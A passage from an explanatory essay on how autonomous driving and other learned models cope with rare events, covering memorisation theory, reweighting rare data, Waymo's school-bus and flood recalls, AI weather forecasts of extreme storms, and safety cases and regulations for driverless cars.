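An older theory gives single examples far more importance. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) wanted to explain why networks fit even the odd and mislabelled images in their training data, which textbooks treat as a fault. In a long-tailed dataset of $n$ examples, many kinds appear only once. Some of these make up about $1/n$ of all cases and will probably come up again, while others are so rare that they never will. A learner can't tell from one example which sort it is, so the best policy is to memorise them all, because ignoring them would lose the useful ones too.

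Feldman measures memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without an example. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(i)=P_{\text{with }i}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)-P_{\text{without }i}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the trained network. A high value means that the network gets the example right only because it was in the training data.

In one worked case, Feldman draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds, where the $k$th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is around 15%. Almost all of that error comes from kinds missing from the data, because they account for 17% of new cases by the Good-Turing estimate and a guess among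 ten labels is wrong nine times in ten.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and gave each image a memorisation score by comparing the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Leaving these out lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size.

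That gap is modest, partly because the memorised images include mislabelled ones. But for 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, at least one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of those test images, exactly one training image had this effect.

A single recording can therefore matter. But ImageNet is an easier case than driving, because most photographs have one right label, so there is less noise, and image networks usually train on the same data many times. In most of the pairs that Feldman and Zhang examined, the two images also looked alike, so memorising the Burlington video might not help much with a tyre that bursts at night. Memorisation also makes labelling mistakes more harmful for rare examples, because if somebody wrongly annotates the only recording of a hazard, the catalogue has no other recordings of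 it to offset the mistake.

### Giving rare examples more weight

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means repeating rare examples during training. Reweighting, which multiplies the errors on those examples by a constant, has a similar effect. If a developer raises a hazard's share by a factor of $c$ either way, its signal becomes $cpT$, and by the formula above, learning takes $c^2$ times fewer steps. Repeating each rare example 100 times would make learning 10,000 times faster, at least while noise remained the obstacle.

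Neither repeating rare examples nor giving their errors more weight adds information, since ten videos of deep floods shown 100 times each are still only ten videos. A weight of 100 can also disrupt training, because it makes an occasional step 100 times its usual size. If the network ends up fitting every training example perfectly, the extra weight has no effect because all the errors are zero. Kunstner and colleagues found that extra weight on rare classes can help plain gradient descent, but they don't consider it a complete solution because it changes the quantity that training minimises.

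Repeating rare examples harms performance on common cases mainly by causing false alarms. Suppose that one in 1,000 dark patches on the road is a pothole and the rest are shadows that look the same. If a developer repeats the potholes 100 times, they make up about 9% of the dark patches in training, and a well-trained model will give every dark patch about a 9% chance of being a pothole. A car that brakes at anything above 5% would then brake for every shadow. If the model outputs a probability, the developer can correct it by dividing the odds by 100. This correction isn't possible for a planner that outputs only a path. Pairing each hazard with a matching harmless scene is a better safeguard in that case, as it was for the model that braked almost everywhere without such pairs.

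Worst-group training sets the weights automatically. The developer sorts the examples into groups, and the training program repeatedly shifts weight toward the group with the largest average error. After each round, for example, the program can multiply each group's weight by $e$ raised to the power of that group's average error. If the average error stayed at 1 for the fallen motorcyclist and 0.01 for ordinary driving, the motorcyclist's share of the weight would grow from one millionth to about half in 14 rounds. In practice, the motorcyclist group's error would fall as its weight grew, and the shift would slow.

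This method protects only groups that somebody has defined. If all pneumothorax images were in one group, training would not give extra weight to patients without a chest drain. Small groups are also a problem because a network can memorise them. If it memorises five recordings of a hazard, its training error on them drops to zero and they lose their extra weight, even if the network would fail on a sixth. A developer can avoid this by measuring the error on recordings kept out of training or on new variations, which the generator in scenario boosting is meant to produce.

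Another approach is to reduce the noise instead of amplifying the signal. In their essay on Meteor, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua interpret several common practices this way, including pretrained image networks and extra training tasks such as detecting objects and drawing maps. Detecting a person lying in the road is a less noisy task than choosing a path because the person has only one correct location, while there may be two good ways past. Labelling several acceptable paths for the same scene, as Waymo's raters did, should also reduce the noise.

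### Adding rare data to driving models

The best measurements of the effect of rare data come from *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The researchers collected about four million short driving demonstrations, totalling 30,000 hours, and sorted them into 23 types. As they increased the training data from 10,000 demonstrations to four million, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188. This exponent is well above 0.1, even though they fitted the curve without a floor.

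They then picked two types that the model handled badly, one of which involved joining a main road from a side road. They kept the total at two million demonstrations. Doubling the examples of these types reduced the error on them by 9.7–16.9%, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8–32.9%. This added only several hundred or a few thousand demonstrations of these types. A 12% reduction through general collection would have taken another two million, judging by the overall curve. Performance on other types should barely suffer, since replacing 2,000 ordinary demonstrations removes only 0.1% of the data.

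These results also allow a rough test of the signal-to-noise formula. Because the formula squares $p$ but not $T$, doubling the share of one type should help that type as much as quadrupling all the data. The overall curve implies a 12% reduction from doubling the data and 23% from quadrupling them. Doubling the rare types gave gains closer to 12%, so there is no sign here of the extra penalty for rarity that the formula predicts. The comparison is rough because the curve averages over all 23 types, and joining a main road is much more common than most hazards.

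Zheng and colleagues also report that models trained on more data gradually became able to plan in new scenes by combining what they had learned. If so, assuming that rare cases are arbitrary and unrelated is too pessimistic for driving.

Lower error does not necessarily mean safer driving. Zheng and colleagues found no power law in reactive simulation, where safety scores improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suggest that further gains in safety may depend more on the mix of data than on the amount. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise found that lower error on recordings did not translate directly into better driving, and that gains differed between lane-keeping, lane changes and turns. However, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study by Baniodeh and colleagues in which error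 on recordings and driving performance corresponded more closely.

*OpenLongTail* compares the effects of training on ordinary and rare clips. The researchers trained NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 further on different sets of clips and ran each version through 53 unusual events in reactive simulation.

| Additional training clips | Average score | Score at complex junctions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.457 |
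| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 0.659 |
| Random clips and NVIDIA's rare clips | 0.764 | 0.743 |
| Random clips, NVIDIA's rare clips and Waymo's rare clips | 0.736 | 0.691 |

Random clips account for nearly 80% of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.764. The rare clips also helped, as the average collision rate fell from 11.1% to zero when the researchers added them. But a developer who compared only the first and third rows would greatly overestimate how much the rare clips contributed.

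Adding Waymo's clips made the model worse at complex junctions, where the collision rate rose from zero to 12.5%. That increase is probably a single crash, since nearly all the rates in this category are multiples of 12.5%. The researchers explain that Waymo's collection has relatively few junctions where a person directs traffic or cones mark the lanes, while such junctions dominate NVIDIA's. The added clips also showed rare cases, but they diluted the specific rare cases the model had to learn from.

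## What happened when missing examples were supplied

Most of the experiments described so far used simulators or recordings. Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin, Texas, is the closest thing to a test on public roads of whether a company can correct an identified mistake. The case is messy because Waymo changed several things at once and has kept most of its figures private. But many of the dates are public, and the Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, which provide a count of the mistakes that doesn't depend on Waymo.

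### Nineteen passes in thirteen weeks

Texas law requires drivers who approach a stopped school bus with its signals on to stop and remain stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and stop-sign arms that swing out from the side of the bus. Human drivers break this law often. The district now counts just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

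Waymo's cars were among the vehicles that illegally passed stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* covers videos of 19 such passes between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. On 17 October, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports of a similar pass in Atlanta.

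Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect. Its cars have long had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, the car slowed to 5 mph, then drove past the extended stop arm.

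By this account, nothing was missing from the data. The feature was old, and the fault appeared only when Waymo changed another part of the software. Training on a catalogue of a thousand school bus recordings would not have prevented the fault, but using the catalogue for testing might have exposed it, if Waymo had run every new release through simulated school bus stops and checked that the car stayed put until the bus's stop arm went in.

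Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and wrote a fix so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, together with other changes to how its cars behave around school buses. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed the form on 10 December, by which time all 3,067 affected cars had the new software.

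### Before and after the update

Austin ISD began to report failures of the fix almost at once. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, counted 19 violations in total, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the update was in place. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* also mentions the five.

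These five passes are weak evidence against the fix, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. All 19 passes on the videos took place by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until the 17th. The next five passes, which brought the district's count to 24 by mid-January, are much stronger evidence, since nearly all must have happened after every car had the update.

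The passes may still have become less frequent. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week earlier (19 passes in about 13 school weeks) to about 0.8 a week between 17 November and mid-January (five passes in roughly six school weeks, allowing for holidays). But if the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed. The Austin count up to January therefore shows that the update did not stop the passes completely, but not whether it reduced them.

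If the fix was incomplete, the cars may have had more than one fault. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the videos do not match Waymo's explanation that the cars stopped and then drove on, because many of them did not visibly stop or even slow down. Waymo's own figures are consistent with a second fault. It linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated by 14 November, but by then the district alone had 19 passes on video. Education Week (2026) adds that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine passes since May 2025. If the first of those was in May, it came three months before the software that Waymo blamed.

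Koopman also compares the cars with human drivers. About 98% of the people who received a school bus citation in Austin that autumn did not receive a second one, while Waymo kept receiving them. His comparison of citations per vehicle is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi is on the road all day and meets far more buses than a private car does. His point about repeat offences is stronger, because Waymo's cars share software, so a repair that works should stop the whole fleet from repeating an offence.

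### Seven buses in a car park

In early December the district offered to help. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs its transport department, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars to a district car park, where his staff provided seven buses from different manufacturers and spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's people asked. After that, he said, there were "another two or three violations".

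Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether this was a direct test of supplying missing examples, let alone a failed one, because Waymo has not said whether the recordings ever entered its training data. In January, after the further passes, the company told a local television station, in a statement Koopman quotes, that the session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was still reviewing what it had learned. Even if the recordings were used for training, the software that made the two or three later mistakes may well have predated them, because a company has to label new data, retrain the model and test the result before it releases anything.

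The session's seven makes of bus, with their lights and arms in different positions, were good material for teaching a model to recognise that a bus is loading. They were less useful for the fault on the recall form, where the car had already begun to yield and then misjudged what the bus was about to do, because the behaviour of a bus parked in an otherwise empty car park doesn't depend on other traffic. To reproduce that fault, Waymo would have needed buses in traffic, or a simulation in which the car's own position affects its predictions.

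### The wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, published a preliminary account of one of the later passes, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the clear, dry morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo came towards a school bus that was picking up children on a road with no central divider. The Waymo stopped, ahead of any other vehicle, and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

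The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. (A recording of the scene would be awkward material for imitation learning.)

The car did the right thing on this pass until a person gave it bad advice, so the mistake was not simply a failure of training. Training still mattered, because software with enough confidence in its reading of the signals would have had no reason to request advice. The request was about whether a particular pattern of lights and arms means stop, which is exactly what the seven buses had shown. If the recordings from the car park made later software more confident, they could have prevented this kind of mistake without correcting how the car responds to a bus.

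Waymo could also have prevented it by retraining the assistants, or by not letting a single answer override a car that had stopped for flashing red lights. A before-and-after count of passes cannot distinguish between these remedies.

### What the federal query adds

The passes continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* covers one on 25 March 2026, when children were loading. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator acted mainly because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had the remedy.

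The weekly rate of school bus passes may have fallen after the update even though most passes came later, because the later period was much longer. Suppose that NHTSA knew of 20 passes before 17 November 2025 and 30 after. The first period contains about 13 school weeks and the second could contain as many as 35, so the rate would have fallen from 1.5 a week to 0.9. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator marked the total as confidential, so the real numbers are not public. NHTSA's query isn't a finding that the remedy failed, though it could lead to a demand for a wider recall.

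Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If correct, this is a large change. At 0.8 passes a week, Austin alone would have produced about 16 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November, and there is almost no chance of getting none by luck.

However, not every illegal pass of a school bus leads to a citation. The incident of 22 September 2025, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, did not, and many school buses elsewhere have no cameras. Waymo could also have changed when and where its cars drive. Even if the cars now behave well, Waymo hasn't published what improved their behaviour. Between January and November it could have trained on the recordings from the car park, on its own logs of school buses, or on neither.

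School buses are also an odd test of a theory about rare events, because Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters with them every week, according to Education Week. The company almost certainly had enough examples, so school buses were probably not an edge case even by Koopman's definition. The case is better evidence that a car can handle a common situation badly for months after its developer has identified the fault and started trying to fix it. Koopman has predicted that end-to-end learning would make such fixes harder, and he suspects it explains the problem with school buses, but Waymo hasn't disclosed enough about its software to check.

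### Keeping cars away from floods

Waymo responded differently to floods. The Washington Times (2026) reports that floodwater in San Antonio swept away a Waymo car that drove into it on 20 April 2026, though nobody was hurt. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo's restrictions on where and when its cars drove took effect the same day, through weather controls and altered maps. They narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at judging water. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, describes the final remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report once it has one.

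The episode therefore offers no evidence, up to that point, on whether examples of floods would have helped. A sensible precaution can also make the question harder to answer. If Waymo's cars met no deep water for a year after April, the maps and weather controls would have succeeded, but that would not show what a car would do if a storm drain backed up on a road that nobody had thought to exclude. To find out, Waymo would have to test on a closed track or in a realistic simulation.

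Koopman wanted the same kind of restriction for school buses. He argued that Waymo should have treated them as outside its domain until it had solved the problem, for instance by avoiding the bus routes and times that every district publishes. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel, and Waymo refused. Restricting the cars would have protected the children sooner than training data would have, but Waymo would have lost some business and some encounters it could learn from.

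### Removing the strongest storms

Neither of these cases has a comparison group. To isolate the effect of the examples, someone has to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether those examples were included, and test both on the same events. This is hard to do with cars on public roads, but weather forecasters can do it because they have decades of global records and can check each forecast against the weather that followed.

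An AI weather model learns in the same kind of loop as a driving network, but it predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. To forecast several days ahead, it feeds its own prediction back in and repeats the step. It contains no equations for how air moves, so it learns about hurricanes only from those in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, tested what happens when the strongest storms are missing from a model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in that data. They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above from anywhere in the world, so the strongest in its training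 data were Category 2, with winds of at most 110 mph. Other versions lacked the strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which have winds of 157 mph or more.

All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so any difference in their forecasts of Category 5 storms is explained by the storms missing from the training data rather than by general damage to the model. A forecaster who looked only at the usual scores would not have noticed that anything was wrong.

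The version trained without strong storms from anywhere could not forecast the Category 5 storms. It predicted storms, but none stronger than about Category 2. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them. This error is dangerous because a forecast of a moderate hurricane might persuade people in the storm's path to stay at home.

Removing strong storms from only one ocean harmed the forecasts far less. A version trained on strong storms elsewhere but none in the North Atlantic still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the model's inputs implicitly reveal the region, so it could have learned that Atlantic storms are never severe.

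### Severity and place

The two removals correspond to two kinds of gap in a hazard catalogue. A catalogue that has floods of every depth in Texas but none in Florida resembles the training data that lacked examples from one ocean. A catalogue whose floods are nearly all shallow resembles the training data that lacked strong storms from every ocean. If roads are like weather, adding shallow floods from more cities would not prepare a car for deep ones. A developer who can add only a few more recordings of a hazard should therefore probably look for the most severe cases, wherever they happened, rather than typical cases from the city where the car will drive.

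A later study by Sun and some of the same colleagues supports this. *Predicting Regional Gray Swans via Translocation* examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought about twice as much rain as any event in the training data for that region. The AI model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to translocation, meaning that the model had learned from similar or stronger storms in other parts of the world. They found no good evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms in the same region.

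Roads are less uniform than the atmosphere, though. Tyres obey the same physics on every motorway, just as air does over every ocean, which suggests that recordings of burst tyres from one country should be useful in others. But the meaning of a police officer's gesture, and whether drivers approaching a stopped school bus from the opposite direction must stop, depend on local law and custom. For these hazards, an example from elsewhere could teach the wrong response.

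The removal was also large. The oceans produce about 20 to 25 storms of Category 3 or above in a typical year, so the version without them lacked roughly 800 storms, each lasting for days. Hundreds of strong storms make a large difference to this model, but the experiment doesn't show whether a handful would have been enough. A catalogue may have only a handful of examples of a rare hazard.

### Later weather models

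FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones are considerably better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. These models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, to show how uncertain the prediction is. The paper scores them on how much probability they put close to what happened. The versions in operational use beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts, and their lead was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe.

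This is evidence against the fear that AI models are good only at ordinary weather. It doesn't overturn the removal experiment, because the newer models did well on severe cyclones after training on examples of them. The evidence is less favourable for events beyond anything on record. *Physics-Based Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several AI models. A physics-based model calculates each storm from equations, so it doesn't need past examples of storms as strong.

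The models in the evaluation of the 178 cyclones were trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather whose coarse grid smooths out the strongest winds. Developers then trained the operational models further on sharper data, the starting conditions of the European centre's high-resolution forecasts. The evaluation found that these models learned the sharper data's relation between wind and air pressure in a storm, but the range of storm strengths they predicted stayed close to ERA5's.

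The additional training changed one aspect of the models' storms but left another largely unchanged. A carmaker could get the same mixed result if it took a model trained mostly on harmless puddles and trained it further on a few realistic floods. The car might recognise deep water more often but still predict that it could drive through it.

### Adding patients

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of adding examples instead of removing them. The researchers assembled 656 photographs of skin conditions on light and dark skin, each with a diagnosis from a laboratory examination of the tissue. Existing AI models did worse on dark skin than on light, and worse on uncommon diseases than on common ones. When the researchers trained models further on the new photographs, the gap in performance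 between light and dark skin closed.

Here a few hundred real examples repaired a known weakness, which is encouraging for anyone who collects them by hand. But dark skin was rare only in the training data, not in the world, so the study is closer to Koopman's yellow raincoats than to exploding manholes. The main result also concerns skin colour, and doesn't establish that the models closed the gap on uncommon diseases. And because all the photographs came from the same clinics, a model could have adapted partly to those clinics' cameras and patients, just as the planners trained on one stretch of German motorway did well when tested there.

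### How a carmaker could run the test

A carmaker with Waymo's numbers could do much better than the Austin record. Suppose that its cars wrongly pass one school bus in 1,000 and that new training data halve this to one in 2,000. If it ran the old and new versions side by side, in the same cities and with the same instructions to remote assistants, it would need about 47,000 encounters with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5,000 encounters a week, split evenly between the two versions, that is about 19 weeks, or half a school year. (Whether it should let the worse version near children for that long is another matter. It could use safety drivers, or have both versions plan in the background while a third one drives.)

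The same trial would take too long for most hazards in a catalogue. A fleet that came across one exploding manhole a week would need about 1,800 years to complete it. For these hazards, developers have to hold examples back from training, as the weather researchers did. They could train one version of a model on the whole catalogue, a second without any recordings of manholes, and a third with smoking manholes but no explosions. They could then compare how the three drive when a manhole explodes in a simulator or on a closed track. Testing the third version would show whether a model can learn to handle the severe form of a hazard from examples of the mild form, which FourCastNet could not do.

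Testing whether added examples help is hard when few recordings of a hazard exist. The recordings used for testing must be kept out of training, so a developer with four videos who sets two aside has only two to train on. A good result could then be luck, and a bad one could mean either that examples don't help or that two were too few.

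## When an incomplete list is good enough

A developer who can't finish a hazard catalogue, and often can't prove that training on it helped, still has to decide whether the cars may carry passengers. Czarnecki, Koopman and Waymo all accept that any list will miss some hazards. To argue that the gaps are tolerable, a developer could point to the fleet's crash record, to the care that went into looking for hazards, or to how the car compares with a careful human driver in each situation.

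### Three divided by the number of miles

The simplest evidence is many miles driven without a failure. A fleet with a true death rate of $r$ per mile has about a 5% chance of driving $3/r$ miles without a death. A developer whose fleet has driven $N$ miles without one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/N$. Hauer and colleagues used a similar calculation for missing types of scenario, with samples in place of miles.

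In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is no worse, a fleet needs about $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Put as a reliability, the human figure means that 99.9999989% of miles pass without a death. (The bar of 99.997% that Russell Ong gave Tech Brew would, if he meant it per mile, allow a failure every 33,000 miles.)

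The rule applies only if the fleet has had no deaths, and even a very safe fleet may have some. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Once deaths occur, the developer has to compare the fleet's death rate with the human rate, which takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, and one 5% safer would need 215 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles, but mostly as a commercial service, so passengers and other road users were exposed to the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

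### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
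| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes.)

The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo weights them toward the districts where its cars drive most and raises the injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo chose this method, but federal rules require it to report its own crashes, and anyone can download the data. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, so the cars almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on these streets.

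A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but Waymo's record does not yet establish one. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in the 271.3 million miles it covers. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to establish a lower rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths, and doesn't report them separately. Its three serious crashes could include between zero and three fatal ones. The 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would then be between 1.1 and 2.9 per 100 million miles, which is no lower than the human figure. This comparison is rough, since the national figure counts deaths on all roads and Waymo's counts crashes on city streets.

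The record is also weak evidence about new cities. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the fewest miles of the five cities, it had gone 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Where human drivers have one serious crash every five million miles, a new fleet would need about 15 million crash-free miles to show that it was safer.

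Waymo also pools results from all its software releases. A single release introduced the school bus fault, so millions of good miles with earlier software did not rule it out.

This test doesn't require a catalogue of hazards. That is a strength in one respect, because unlisted hazards still affect the crash record in proportion to how often they occur. Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars failed in the difficult situations that human drivers handle. This is convincing for pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, because its fleet encounters them regularly. But a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles would have appeared about three times in the fleet's record, and the car could have failed every time without visibly changing the average crash rate.

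Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It does not use the crash record for this decision.

### Known and unknown hazards

Engineers who write such arguments usually rely on ISO 21448. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera may fail to show a red light against a low sun. In ISO 21448, the low sun is a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction that contributes to harm.

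The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are safe for this system and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops for a sofa in its lane, and tests have confirmed it | Low sun hides red lights from the camera, and engineers have found the fault |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick, but nobody has checked | The car would drive over a smoking manhole, but nobody has checked |

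Developers reduce the known unsafe area by improving the car or by restricting where and when it drives. They have to reduce the unknown unsafe area by searching for scenarios through analysis, simulation with varied conditions, and long drives on real roads. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known unsafe area, where engineers can work on it. The standard requires developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, judged by criteria they have set and justified, but it doesn't require them to empty either area.

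A catalogue entry does not by itself make a scenario known in this sense. Everybody knew that roads flood, but Waymo apparently didn't know how its software would respond to deep water. Czarnecki's 347 conditions are therefore things to test, and a developer learns nothing about the car just by reading the list. A condition may also be harmless for one system and a trigger for another. Yellow clothing caused the vision system that Koopman's team tested to fail, but it might make no difference to a car with lidar.

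Developers cannot measure the unknown unsafe area by looking at the list, but estimating the unseen mass gives them some idea of its size.

### A list with an argument attached

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, is about the safety case. Czarnecki describes its lists of hazards as extensive, though they cover the driving system more than the road. The lists work as prompts, so for each relevant item the developer has to explain how the car deals with the hazard or why it doesn't apply, and an independent assessor examines the argument. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and no minimum number of scenarios.

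It also expects developers to keep checking the argument after release. If a safety case includes the claim that the car never enters deep water, the developer should track how often cars do, because crash records would reveal the problem only after a crash. Even one entry into deep water disproves the claim, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the developer then has to find out which part of the argument was wrong.

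This approach is a reasonable way to handle an incomplete list, because it requires the developer to look for gaps and act on any they find. Its weakness is that the developer writes the argument and chooses most of the thresholds. An assessor may find it much harder to tell that the flood tests were too easy than to notice that the list has no entry for floods.

### What a careful driver could foresee

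Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed a test that relies less on the developer's paperwork. They would hold a computer driver to the duty of care that the law already imposes on people. If a careful, competent human driver would have avoided the harm, the computer driver would be negligent and its manufacturer would be liable. The injured person would not have to find a defect in millions of lines of code. A good average safety record would be no defence, just as twenty years of careful driving doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light.

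Under this test, some gaps in a catalogue are excusable. A careful driver could not foresee a meteorite, and could do nothing about a bridge that collapses ten metres ahead, so a manufacturer wouldn't be negligent for failing to prepare a car for either. Smoke from a manhole is a harder case, because a careful driver from New York might know what it can mean when a visitor might not.

A catalogue could help to settle such cases. A published video is evidence that the hazard happens and that people could have known about it, and Czarnecki suggests that regulators could use his catalogue to assess which hazards are reasonably foreseeable. His own reference point is a licensed, alert and unimpaired driver, whose reactions may not always be the best possible. A regulator could show a panel of such drivers the seconds before each danger develops, stop the video and ask what they would do. If most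 of them noticed the smoke and kept away, the car should too. (Britain already tests learner drivers on their ability to spot developing hazards in video clips.)

The panel's answers couldn't be the whole standard, because drivers often do the wrong thing. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin along with the Waymo. The standard should be what a careful driver would do, so the law and expert judgement sometimes have to take precedence over the panel's answers.

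A car could also pass on every entry in the catalogue and still fall short of this standard. When Koopman saw a dog on its hind legs in the road, he slowed down before he knew there was a leash, and he didn't need a list to do so. A careful driver can respond sensibly to something unfamiliar, and a machine must do the same to meet the standard. To test for this, a developer would have to keep whole categories out of training, for example 50 of the 347 conditions, and compare the car with careful drivers on those. If the car did much worse on them than on the rest, it would still depend on the list.

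### European rules on rare scenarios

The European Union has the most detailed legal requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles before sale. It requires the driving system to handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" within its operational design domain. Its definition of critical scenarios explicitly mentions edge cases, such as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

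Some scenarios come with exact numbers. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the car's maximum braking (6 metres per second squared if its passengers wear seat belts), $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds the system has to start braking and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full force. At a difference of 60 km/h, the result is 1.64 seconds. Elsewhere the regulation gives human drivers a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which would raise the figure to about 3.0. In this situation a machine therefore has to do much better than a careful human. (The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.)

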